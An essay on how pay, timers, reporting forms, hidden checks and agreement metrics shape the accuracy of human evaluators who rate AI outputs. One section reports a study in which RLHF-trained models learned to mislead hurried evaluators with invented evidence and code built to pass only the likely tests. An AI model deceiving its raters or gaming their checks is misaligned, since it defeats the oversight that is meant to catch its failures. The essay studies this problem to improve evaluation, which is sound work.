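For *Making Data Work Count* (2023), Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues studied two outsourcing centers in India. One of the researchers spent 160 hours there in the summer of 2022, watching annotators label data and check the output of AI systems for clients. Observation like this can show how people at neighboring desks deal with a target, which surveys and news reports can't.

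Nearly every project tracked hourly output. One team leader told annotators to finish at least 25 events an hour and let them go to lunch only once they had. On another project, a daily report compared each person's average handling time with a baseline agreed with the client and marked the result in green or red. Whenever a reviewer changed an annotator's verdict, the center logged an error against that annotator. Speed, accuracy, attendance and "goodwill" went into a performance score from 1 to 4.

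The centers set their targets through what they called benchmarking. A team worked on a new kind of task for about an hour, and its average became the proposed target, which the client had to approve. On a mapping project, the team arrived at 50 tasks an hour and the client expected 60 to 70, which would have cut the time per task from 72 seconds to between 51 and 60. Managers had a reason to accept the higher target because they hoped to sell the same client more work. Teams were also still fresh during the hour in which they were measured. A senior manager complained that clients did not acknowledge that annotators who repeat the same task for long periods cannot keep up their initial pace.

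In a project that compared products for sale, an annotator called Teju could not tell whether one item was a film or a video game. Her colleagues each read the description and weren't sure either. One of them, Ram, advised her to skip it, because if their accuracy dropped, "they will call for a meeting and lecture us". He was more worried about errors than time, since a skipped task could not become an error. Asking for help also took time from everyone who joined in, and the center credited each task to only one person.

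A shop that confuses a film with a game harms nobody, and Chandhiramowuli and colleagues did not measure how often annotators skipped such items. But if a vendor counts errors and permits skipping, an evaluator who is unsure about the ginkgo answer would have the same incentive to skip it. The client would then get ratings mainly for answers that were easy to judge.

### When skipping is forbidden

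Until December 2024, GlobalLogic told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics. New instructions, first reported by TechCrunch, instead required them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Raters could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if harmful content required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to give the task to "someone better".

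An invented example shows how many failures evaluators miss under each rule. Of 1,000 answers, 900 are within the evaluators' knowledge, and 40 of those are failures. The other 100 require medical knowledge, and 30 of those are failures, so the true failure rate is 7%. Evaluators find 90% of the failures in the first group but only 20% of those in the medical group, where a doctor would find 90%.

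| Rule | Answers rated | Failures reported | Recorded failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators skip all medical answers | 900 | 36 | 4.0% |
| Evaluators must rate everything | 1,000 | 42 | 4.2% |
| Evaluators pass medical answers to a doctor | 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% |

If nobody follows up on skipped answers, the no-skip rule does slightly better, because even a layperson notices a few medical failures. The rule also stops evaluators from using "lack of expertise" as an excuse to avoid long answers. But it leaves 24 missed medical failures among ratings that look complete. When evaluators can skip freely, the client can see that 100 answers have no rating and find someone qualified to assess them.

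The required note could give the client the same information. If the client pulled out every rating with a note and sent those answers to a specialist, it could get the result in the bottom row without allowing skips. In a statement quoted by Engadget and Android Authority, Google calls the ratings a helpful data point "when taken in aggregate" but does not explain what happens to the notes. If the notes are left out of the aggregate, a layperson's guess counts as much as an informed rating.

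Google also told Engadget that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters assess only what they understand, such as formatting. But a super rater on the US west coast told the Guardian that he had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics despite having "no knowledge" of either, and that he got several questions a day he felt unqualified to handle. Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests whether answers accurately reflect the material a model is given. Such a test can catch a misreported source, but it is less suited to catching a false claim like the one about ginkgo if the model made it without a source document.

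### What evaluators miss in three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people with little time judge answers from models trained to please human raters. They hired 35 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each evaluator saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct decision or $1.50 for a wrong one.

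The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Finishing one within the time limit would mean reading more than 1,200 words a minute, several times most people's speed, so evaluators had to search for the relevant lines or rely on the model's argument. The correct answers came from groups of people who had no time limit.

The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which barely improved the models' correctness but made their wrong answers much more persuasive. In one version of the experiment, evaluators caught 59% of wrong answers before RLHF and 35% after. In another, the share fell from 53% to 30%. The paper reports the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, which it calls the false positive rate. In the first version, evaluators made the wrong decision 58.5% of the time after RLHF, which is worse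 than chance. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent but false arguments.

In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a computer program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated such evaluators by rewarding a model for passing just two. The model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the tests people were likely to try. Evaluators' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

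The study shows that training can make a model's failures harder for hurried people to catch. It can't show how much of the problem came from the hurry, because the researchers never varied the time limit. Giving evaluators more time during training may not be enough to prevent this effect. In the first version of the question-answering experiment, the reward came from ratings by people with no time limit, and the resulting model still misled people who had three minutes. The study used small models from 2023. Today's models make fewer mistakes on such questions but argue far better, so detection rates could now be higher or lower.

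### Does more time help?

Records of how long people worked can't settle whether time limits lower the quality of their work. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), workers on Mechanical Turk had up to six minutes to label an example and explain their choice. The researchers rejected 49.2% of the submissions. Approved submissions took three minutes on average and all submissions together took 2 minutes 20 seconds, which implies about 1 minute 40 seconds for the rejected ones. Slower work was better here, but workers typically stopped well before the limit, and common reasons for rejection were copied text and missing explanations. Workers who paste in answers finish quickly, and extra time would not have made them more careful.

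An experiment avoids this problem by setting how much time each person gets, as *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) did with nearly 400 people. Those with sufficient time were better at evaluating relevance, trustworthiness and stance, and each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment also varied access to a language model. Among people with sufficient time, those who could use the model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, while those without it scored 44.3%. The paper urges caution about this result because the effect was modest, but it is a reason to doubt that raters can safely make up for a short timer by asking Gemini.

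These participants were not paid to look for safety failures over a full shift, so the benefit could be much larger or smaller for evaluators. The direction of the effect fits what ordinary AI users said in interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). Under time pressure, they cared more about finishing a task than about understanding how the model had produced its output, and they commonly checked only the visible result. Some chose to check less, while others didn't notice at the time that they were checking less. An evaluator who didn't notice couldn't warn the client that a timer was too short.

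### The case for timers

Timers solve problems for clients and, sometimes, for workers. A client that pays by the hour without a limit can't predict its costs, and an evaluator can bill for time they didn't work. A flat fee per task moves the risk of a task running long to the evaluator. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which flat fees based on a pilot cost 168% more than fees based on the actual average time, and another case in which flat fees fell 16% short of the intended minimum wage. A time limit keeps the work closer to the amount of time the fee was meant to cover.

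One experiment tested how time limits affect label quality by randomly assigning 30 online workers to view pictures of dogs for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds and then name the breed, with no limit on the time to answer. Each worker labeled 250 pictures. Longer viewing times improved accuracy, but with diminishing returns, and taking the majority answer kept the combined labels accurate. A mood questionnaire suggested that workers preferred the shorter limits.

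Recognizing a dog is mostly perception, so looking for three seconds instead of two adds little. Checking a medical claim means finding a source and reading it, which may take six minutes to produce any result. Some of the older research that Lim and colleagues review is closer to an evaluator's job. In one study, mild time pressure improved students' reading comprehension, but severe pressure reduced it. A timer that discourages daydreaming may therefore help, while one that leaves no time to look anything up will probably hurt. The point at which a timer starts to hurt must depend on the task, which is a reason not to set the same limit for identifying slurs and checking drug doses.

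In the dog experiment, disagreement between workers also helped to identify the pictures that needed more time. A client could likewise give every answer a short first review and send the disputed ones back without a timer, which would save a good deal of money on easy answers. This would not help with the persuasive wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because when most hurried evaluators accept the same mistake, there may be no dispute to prompt a second review.

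## When reporting a failure takes extra work

On some rating screens, an evaluator can pass a model's answer with one click, but to report a failure they must also choose a category of harm, write a justification or supply a corrected answer. This extra work gives evaluators a reason to pass failures they have already noticed, however much time they have, whereas a short timer causes mistakes mainly because they don't have time to check.

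The careful evaluator from the earlier example finds 90 of the 100 failures in 1,000 answers. Suppose they also wrongly suspect 18 acceptable answers. If either verdict takes one click, they report all 108. Now suppose each report requires a three-minute form, which costs 75 cents in lost earnings at that evaluator's piece rate, so they pass the 24 answers they are least sure about, half of which are real failures. The client receives 84 reports and records a failure rate of 8.4% instead of 10.8%. Missed failures rise from 10 to 22 and false alarms fall from 18 to 6. The total stays at 28 errors, so a client that looks only at accuracy sees 97.2% in both cases and won't notice the change. The 12 extra misses are also harder to detect than skipped tasks, which leave gaps in the data, because they look like ordinary passes.

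### How people learn to say no

Survey researchers have studied this behavior for years and call it motivated misreporting. Many questionnaires contain filter questions, such as whether someone bought clothes last month, and a yes leads to more questions about the purchase. People tend to say yes less often when the follow-ups come right after each yes than when the interviewer asks all the filter questions first.

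Early experiments used questions about mental health, so people might have said no to avoid a painful subject. *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format* (Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues, 2011) used mainly nonsensitive topics and still found an effect. The effect grew with the number of filter questions and was larger when the follow-ups were harder. Another possible explanation was that some people say yes to almost anything, especially in a long run of yes-or-no questions. *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys* (Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues, 2014) tested this by comparing answers in a telephone survey with administrative records. It found much stronger support for the view that people start saying no once they learn that a yes brings more questions.

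Eckman and colleagues also found that the effect doesn't always appear. Eckman's *Motivated Misreporting* summarizes later studies, some of which found no effect. People who took part in four rounds of the US Consumer Expenditure Survey had plenty of chances to learn which answers led to follow-up questions, but their answers tended to improve over time.

Survey interviewers are closer to evaluators than respondents are, because they do this work for a living and have more at stake than their time. *Interviewer Effects on a Network-Size Filter Question* (Josten and Trappmann, 2016) examines a German panel survey that asked how many close friends and relatives people had outside their household. In its third year, the survey added five follow-up questions about each of the three closest contacts, so an interviewer could avoid up to 15 questions by recording fewer people. Face-to-face interviewers,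 who earned a fixed sum per interview and worked without close supervision, recorded fewer than three contacts for 28.7% of respondents the year before the change and 40.2% the year it was made. For telephone interviewers, who earned an hourly wage and were monitored by supervisors, the share was 13.6% and then 14.1%.

Among people who saw the same face-to-face interviewer in both years, the average number of contacts, counting no more than three, fell from 2.46 to 2.19 when the follow-up questions were added. This saved about 1.3 follow-up questions per interview. Among people interviewed by telephone both times, the average stayed at about 2.75. People without a listed phone number may have fewer friends, which could explain why the two groups differed from the start, but not why only the face-to-face average fell.

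The comparison can't separate the effects of pay and supervision. According to Josten and Trappmann, Kreuter and colleagues varied the pay of monitored telephone interviewers and found that paying them by the case or by the hour made no difference. Monitoring seems to have kept the interviewers honest, but it would probably work less well for evaluators. A supervisor listening to a call can hear someone name three friends and notice if the interviewer enters two, whereas a vendor's supervisor who sees the verdict "acceptable" has to read the model's answer to know whether the evaluator left anything out.

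Experience may make the problem worse. *Do interviewers manipulate responses to filter questions?* (Kosyakova, Skopek and Eckman, 2015) found that interviewers who were paid per case and had little monitoring recorded fewer yes answers as they gained experience with a survey, while monitored interviewers who were paid hourly recorded more. Josten and Trappmann looked for a similar trend in answers to the question about friends and did not find one.

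### Checking an AI's figures

An experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, comes closer to an evaluator's work. They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to mark it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and knew the right answers from expert labels.

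The researchers randomly assigned participants to eight groups by varying three features of the task. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the others only had to mark it. For half, the first three figures were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong. Half could also win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, by ranking among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong and three were correct.

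Participants who had to type in a value marked fewer figures as incorrect. They missed more errors but also made fewer needless corrections. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%, p = 0.028). In a regression that controlled for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent, accuracy no longer differed, but these participants still made fewer corrections, including needless ones. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to underreport errors as weak.

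With four wrong figures and three correct ones, accuracy can rise by two points while people miss more errors only if the rate of needless corrections falls by roughly five points or more. If, say, the share of errors missed rose by three points, the rate of needless corrections must have fallen by nearly nine points. In a safety test where only 10% of answers are failures, the same two changes would raise accuracy by about 7.5 points, even though evaluators would miss three more of every 100 failures. So the rarer failures are, the more a burdensome form can seem to improve the work.

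The bonus had no meaningful effect. Someone with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence, about 4% of the base pay, and Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. They also think participants may already have been doing their best and were limited by the task's difficulty. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions in the instructions, even though those definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

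People who saw the AI give three wrong figures in a row early on were not noticeably better at catching later errors either. If evaluators behave the same way, a client can't count on a run of bad answers to make them more alert.

Attitudes toward AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more skeptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favored AI. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so skeptics may have done better for another reason, such as more practice reading tables. Still, the result gives clients a reason not to recruit evaluators mainly from enthusiastic users of their products.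 Beck and colleagues have a similar worry about AI researchers who check automated systems themselves.

### From emissions figures to safety ratings

The effect could well be stronger in safety evaluation. An emissions figure is right or wrong, but many model answers are borderline, and an evaluator who would rather not fill in a form can sincerely decide that a borderline answer is fine. Josten and Trappmann similarly suggest that interviewers may have seen the question on friends as a safe place to save time, because it is less objective than a question about employment. Explaining why medical advice is dangerous is also harder than copying a number from a table, and Kreuter and colleagues found a larger effect when the follow-ups were harder.

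Distressing content gives evaluators another reason to choose "acceptable". To justify reporting a violent or sexual answer, they may have to reread and describe it, whereas accepting it takes one click and removes it from view. Kreuter and colleagues asked mainly nonsensitive questions and the emissions task used tables, so neither study can show how much this matters. The emissions task was also short, and Beck and colleagues point out that typing in corrections might come to feel more burdensome in a longer one.

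On the other hand, professional evaluators may see reporting failures as the purpose of their job, and a vendor can train them and review their work. They may also worry more about the consequences of missing a dangerous answer than participants did about those of a wrong emissions figure.

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) compared five versions of a task in which people labeled tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The 917 labelers earned a fixed hourly wage. One version put all the options on a single screen, where marking both kinds took an extra click. The other four asked about each kind separately, so a yes took no more work than a no. On the single screen, people labeled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech and 51.6% as offensive. In the other versions, the shares were 28.2% to 33.5% for hate speech and 54.4% to 59.0% for offensive language.

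People avoiding extra clicks would explain this, but there are other explanations. The hate speech button came first on the single screen, and seeing both options together may have made people distinguish too sharply between them. An earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues cite found the opposite for offensive language, with 40.0% labeled offensive on one screen and 35.4% or 33.8% on two, depending on the order. Neither experiment had agreed right answers, so the extra labels could be real cases that people would otherwise have missed, or false alarms.

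### Making reports less costly

One remedy is to require the same work whether an answer passes or fails. If every answer in the example needed a three-minute form, the forms would take 50 hours and cost $750 at $15 an hour, one and a half times the cost of the review itself. Evaluators would probably start pasting in stock phrases. A cheaper version requires evaluators to complete a few short yes-or-no questions about every answer, such as whether it contains medical advice and whether that advice could hurt someone. With either version, the client should expect more false alarms. In the example, removing the imbalance leads evaluators to report 12 more real failures and 12 more false alarms.

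The client could also let evaluators judge a whole batch before they fill in any forms, as in surveys that ask all the filter questions first. Eckman and colleagues found that this order gave more accurate answers, but Kreuter and colleagues found no reduction in error and more missing answers to the follow-up questions. *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions*, which tested parts of the Consumer Expenditure Survey, suggests that asking the filter questions first may also be more mentally tiring. Evaluators would have to reread each answer they reported before explaining what was wrong with it, and after the first batch they would know that reporting a failure means filling in a form.

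Paying evaluators for the time they spend on reports costs little by comparison. At $15 an hour, 108 three-minute forms cost $81. A flat 75 cents per report would cost the same but encourage false alarms, because an evaluator who can fill in a plausible form in one minute would earn $45 an hour. Paying for the actual minutes and leaving them out of any quota or timer is safer, although some evaluators may then take longer than they need.

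Extra pay doesn't always solve the problem, however. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers drew a box around every face in photographs containing one to 14 faces. Each face a worker noticed meant another box to draw, and workers found a smaller share of the faces in crowded pictures. The researchers scored the boxes from 0 to 100 by how well they matched the real faces, with zero for a missed face. Workers scored 73.7 when their pay depended only on whether a picture had more than seven faces, and 69.1 when the researchers set the pay in advance at four cents per face. The score fell to 59.5 when the researchers guaranteed only four cents per picture and promised the rest as a bonus for correct boxes. Hettiachchi and colleagues think workers were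 unwilling to do extra work without guaranteed pay. If so, a client should guarantee payment for the time spent on a report, even if a reviewer later rejects it.

Beck and colleagues recommend, but did not test, a two-stage design in which one group only judges whether an answer is wrong and another corrects the flagged ones. Hettiachchi and colleagues tried something similar by having some workers mark faces with points and others draw the boxes. The score was 71.7, not significantly different from the ordinary method's, and the average task time was more than three times as long. In the safety example, a second evaluator who spends six minutes reading each of the 108 flagged answers and three minutes on the form needs about 16 hours, which costs $243. This also gives the client a second opinion on the 18 false alarms.

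The second evaluator may face the same temptation as the first. If rejecting a flag takes one click and confirming it takes a form, they may reject real failures to avoid the extra work, so both decisions should require a short explanation. The second evaluator may also miss the problem, especially if the first happened to know something about the subject. An optional note with the flag, even just "ginkgo doesn't treat this", would pass that knowledge on.

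## Hidden checks and quality scores

Clients and vendors know that evaluators can gain by being careless, so they test the evaluators as well as the model. They mix in hidden check questions whose correct answers they already know. They also calculate agreement scores, which show how often an evaluator's answers match those of other evaluators or a reviewer, and have reviewers audit some finished work. An evaluator who does badly may lose pay for a task, a bonus or access to the project.

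Two research projects used fairly typical versions of these checks. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) required people who wrote test questions for AI models to first score 95% on jobs with known answers. Auditors then reviewed 10% of the finished jobs and accepted or rejected them. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) used 47 outside contractors who had relevant degrees and earned $35 an hour. A separate team could exclude contractors for failing attention checks or agreeing too rarely with others, and it excluded one.

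Commercial vendors automate much of this checking. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that check every task against the project's rules, while human experts review the edge cases. The company reports that AI labs accept 97% of its data on the first pass. That rate is weak evidence about missed failures, because a client can't reject a wrong "safe" verdict that it hasn't noticed.

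### How large the penalty has to be

In the earlier $1.50 example, a careful six-minute review finds 90% of failures and a quick two-minute one finds 50%. Now let a share g of the tasks be hidden checks that contain a known failure, and let F be what the evaluator loses by missing one. The average loss per task is 0.1gF for the careful evaluator and 0.5gF for the quick one. Careful work pays at least as well per minute if

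(1.5 − 0.1gF) / 6 ≥ (1.5 − 0.5gF) / 2.

Multiplying both sides by 6 gives 1.5 − 0.1gF ≥ 4.5 − 1.5gF, so gF must be at least 3/1.4, or about $2.14. F must therefore be at least about $107 if 2% of tasks are checks, or about $21 if 10% are. At the break-even point both evaluators earn $12.86 an hour, less than the original $15, because the careful one also pays for honest mistakes.

A loss of $107 is about seven hours' pay for careful work. Vendors withhold pay more often than they impose fines, and withholding pay may not be enough. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017), a paper on extracting rules from online data, describes putting one test question in each set and paying nothing for the set to anyone who misses it. In the example, the careful evaluator would be paid for 90% of sets and earn $13.50 an hour, while the quick one would be paid for half and still earn $22.50. Changing the size of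 the set makes no difference, because a larger set raises the penalty but makes checks proportionally rarer.

To make careful work worth a worker's time, the vendor therefore has to threaten future earnings too. That threat works on someone who expects months of steady work, but much less on someone whose project may end on Friday. The Outlier suspension that a worker in India described to AlgorithmWatch shows that platforms can cut off future earnings, although Outlier did not cite a missed check. Workers with spare accounts lose less when they are removed. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, which summarizes The Verge's interviews with more than two dozen annotators, reports that some keep several accounts in case they are suspended. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group offering verified Outlier accounts.

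Severe penalties also affect careful evaluators. If g is 2%, an evaluator who carefully reviews 400 answers in a 40-hour week will meet eight checks and has a 57% chance of failing at least one. A vendor that removed evaluators after one failed check would lose most of its careful ones within a week. Judging evaluators on their record over many checks is fairer but takes longer.

The penalty is harder to set when failures are rare, because it has to be larger. Suppose 10% of tasks are checks, which the vendor draws at random from expert-labeled answers, and 2% of those answers are failures. Then g is 0.2% and F must be $1,071. Audits have the same problem. If a reviewer rechecks 10% of all answers and spots 90% of the failures among them, F must be $238 when 10% of answers are failures and $1,190 when 2% are.

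The vendor can address this by planting failures more often than they naturally occur. If 2% of tasks are planted failures and only one real answer in a thousand is a failure, about 95% of the failures an evaluator meets are planted. That may keep evaluators alert, but it also gives them a lot of practice recognizing the vendor's checks. The vendor can also plant only the kinds of failure it already knows about, so an evaluator who never looks for new kinds will not lose points on the checks.

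### Why "safe" is such a safe answer

If 2% of outputs are failures, an evaluator who always answers "safe" without reading them is right 98% of the time. *Inside the data factory*, a guide by the data vendor Labelbox to its quality measures, describes agreement above 75–80% as generally good, though the threshold depends on the complexity of the task. Two evaluators who always answer "safe" would exceed that threshold because they agree on every output.

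Chance-corrected agreement is meant to solve this. The best-known version, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if two people gave each answer as often as they actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If one person always answers "safe" and the correct answer is "safe" 98% of the time, Pₒ and Pₑ are both 98%, so kappa is zero.

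Kappa can be misleading when one category is rare. An evaluator might catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag about 2% of the other outputs. When half of the outputs are failures, this person agrees with the correct answers 94% of the time and kappa is 0.88. When only 2% are failures, agreement rises to 97.8%, but kappa falls to 0.61. A client that requires a kappa of 0.7 on every project would accept this evaluator on the first project and reject them on the second, even though they are equally good at both. Kappa is also less stable when failures are rare. With 20 failures among 1,000 outputs, missing three more lowers it from 0.61 to 0.53.

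James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, discusses an alternative called Gwet's AC1 that is more stable when one category dominates. For two categories, it takes chance agreement to be 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of outputs that the two sides flag. This becomes very small when failures are rare, which brings the original problem back:

| Evaluator (1,000 outputs, 20 failures) | Agreement with correct answers | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
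|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "safe" | 98.0% | 0 | 0.980 |
| Finds 18 failures, raises 20 false alarms | 97.8% | 0.61 | 0.977 |

The person who reads nothing scores slightly higher on both raw agreement and AC1. The detection and false-alarm rates avoid this problem, provided the client has enough known failures to estimate them.

Even an overall score on hidden checks can mislead. *Benchmarking Soundtrack Recommendation Systems with SRBench* (2013) used one trap question for every five regular ones and rejected work from people who had answered at least 100 questions but got fewer than 65% of the traps right. The rule was meant to catch people guessing at random, who get about half right. Suppose a safety test used it with traps that were half failures and half acceptable answers. Someone who always answers "safe" would get 50% and be caught. The quick evaluator would get 75% and pass,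 despite missing half of the failures. The vendor needs both kinds of trap, because people could pass a test with only failures by flagging everything, but it should score the two kinds separately.

Agreement scores do catch some bad work. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers label Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither. All the workers had approval rates of at least 98% on earlier tasks, yet a few prolific ones were labeling posts without reading them. The researchers flagged anyone who matched the majority of the other workers less than 25% of the time. After new workers relabeled the flagged workers' posts, average agreement with the majority rose from 75% to 87% in one affected batch and from 71% to 91% in the other.

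For later batches, the researchers admitted only workers who had matched the majority at least half the time. This rule was good at catching random guessers, but 78% of the posts in the final dataset are labeled "neither", so a worker who noticed this and gave that answer every time would probably have qualified.

Agreement between evaluators is also weak evidence that they are right. James points out that tight deadlines push people toward superficial judgments, which can raise agreement without making the judgments more accurate. An agreement score, like a fine for disagreeing, penalizes an evaluator who alone catches a mistake or who sincerely differs from the rest about what is harmful.

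### Golden questions and hidden effort

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, examine how well hidden checks work when people adjust their effort to them. In one version of their model, an annotator comparing two answers judges properly with probability θ, which represents effort, and otherwise picks at random. The company can't observe θ, so it estimates it from n golden questions by finding the value that makes the annotator's answers most likely. It pays a base wage and adds a fixed bonus if the estimate is high enough. Annotators know the rule and choose the effort that best balances expected pay against the burden of the work.

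If annotators' effort were fixed, a few more checks would make the verdict almost certain, because the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of checks, n. But annotators who are sure to pass can ease off and still probably pass, so they settle near the pass mark, where luck matters more. Liu and colleagues prove that under the best bonus scheme, the gap between what the company gets and what it would get if it could dictate effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 checks to 100 reduces that quantity by 58%, which is useful but much slower than the exponential rate.

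The result assumes that annotators dislike risk. If they were indifferent to it, a single check would be enough as long as the penalty were large. The condition gF ≥ $2.14 assumes this indifference, since it treats a loss of $214 on 1% of tasks like a loss of $21 on 10% of them. An evaluator with rent to pay will not see those as equivalent, and may want a higher wage to accept the first. Frequent checks with modest penalties are therefore better for workers, and probably for the client too.

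Liu and colleagues suggest using a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred. In the example where 2% of items are checks, a careful evaluator sees one every five hours and would need 250 hours to see 50, by which time many people will have left the project.

The paper also recommends choosing checks that have a clear answer and look like ordinary tasks. To find them, the researchers used a reward model, which predicts human preferences, and picked the pairs of answers for which its predictions were most confident. They tested these checks with 90 people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. Each person saw nine pairs of answers and chose the safer answer in each. Two of the pairs were checks, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. Half the participants saw ordinary-looking checks, while the other half saw the same questions with an added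 line telling them which answer to select.

With ordinary-looking checks, people who passed were right on 92.2% of the remaining questions, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With obvious checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Both kinds of check identified weaker annotators. The ordinary-looking ones seemed to do it better, but with 45 people in each group and only seven other questions per person, that difference could easily be chance. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment also can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful.

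Checks with very clear answers are usually easy, which limits what a client can learn from them about safety work. In one of the golden questions, a person asks how to use social media to make an ex feel bad. One answer advises against it and the other gives instructions. Someone skimming will usually get that right. If quick evaluators answered 80% of such checks correctly and careful ones 95%, the penalty needed when 2% of items are checks would rise from $107 to $273. An evaluator could also pass every check of this kind and still miss the ginkgo answer, unless the client had medical experts write harder checks.

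### Paying for informative agreement

Peer prediction tries to reward effort without known answers by paying people according to how well their answers predict those of others. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, trace it to work by Miller and colleagues in 2005, which required the client to know in advance how closely people's honest answers were related. Later versions dropped that requirement by comparing answers across many tasks.

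In the version that Zhang and colleagues build on, an evaluator gains a point for giving the same verdict as a colleague on the same output, and loses one for matching the colleague's verdict on a different output. Two evaluators who always answer "safe" match every time in both comparisons, so their average score is zero. If 10% of outputs are failures and two careful evaluators each find 90% of them with no false alarms, their verdicts match 98.2% of the time on the same output and 83.6% of the time across different outputs, for an average score of 0.146. A quick evaluator paired with a careful one scores 0.081.

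This would not by itself remove the reward for speed. The quick evaluator's score per task is a little over half the careful one's, but they finish three times as many tasks, so they would still earn more per hour if paid in proportion to the score. The client would have to set a minimum score or limit the number of tasks. The score is also less useful when failures are rare. If only 2% of outputs are failures, two careful evaluators score 0.032, and it takes many shared tasks to distinguish that from zero.

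The method also assumes that more than one person judges each output, that every evaluator judges many, and that the outputs are similar enough for comparing verdicts across them to make sense. Most importantly, it assumes that verdicts match because evaluators read carefully. Suppose two evaluators flag every answer that contains a swear word and pass everything else, and 10% of answers contain one. They always agree when judging the same answer, and their verdicts on two different answers match 82% of the time, so they score 0.18, which is higher than the careful pair's score. Two people in a hurry may well hit on the same shortcut without conspiring.

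A chatbot can supply a shared shortcut of this kind. Zhang and colleagues propose that the client also have a chatbot label the tasks, and compare verdicts only between tasks that received the same label. People who copied the chatbot will give much the same answer on all of those tasks, so their gains and losses will roughly cancel out. Someone who notices things the chatbot missed can still score well.

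The researchers tested this on four sets of human labels by replacing some of the people with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or gave the most common label 90% of the time. When the task was judging whether comments were toxic, an honest worker had a higher raw agreement score than a cheat in about 60% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary peer prediction raised this to 89%, and the corrected version to 91%. When the task was choosing the better of two model answers, the figures were 65% for raw agreement, 70% for ordinary peer prediction and 85% for the corrected version. In that dataset, GPT-4's labels initially correlated more strongly with a person's than two experts' labels did with each other, so a client relying on raw correlation could have preferred the cheats.

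These cheats were simple, and the correction works best when the client uses the same model as the cheaters. The proofs also don't cover an evaluator who first judges the answer and then mixes in the chatbot's opinion, unless the client's own chatbot labels account for nearly all of the shared pattern. Peer prediction is therefore more promising for finding suspicious evaluators, whose work a person can then review, than for setting pay automatically.

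### Learning the checks and pleasing the reviewer

Evaluators who do the same job for weeks get to know its hidden checks. If a vendor has 50 checks and puts them in 10% of tasks, an evaluator who completes 30 tasks an hour meets three checks an hour and could see all 50 in about 17 hours. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) warns that people who control several accounts may identify the test tasks and avoid detection. Colleagues can also identify them by comparing the tasks they have seen, and the annotators The Verge interviewed shared advice in private WhatsApp groups.

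Once evaluators recognize the checks, they can answer those correctly and skim everything else. The client then sees a detection rate close to 100% on the checks, while the real rate stays at 50%. To prevent this, the vendor has to keep replacing the checks, which means paying experts to find and confirm new failures. To save money, it may let evaluators settle the correct answers instead. Labelbox, for instance, recommends creating missing reference answers by taking the consensus and having highly trusted people verify it. If most evaluators passed the ginkgo answer and the person verifying it knew no more medicine than they did, "safe" would become the official answer, and the next evaluator to catch the mistake would fail the check.

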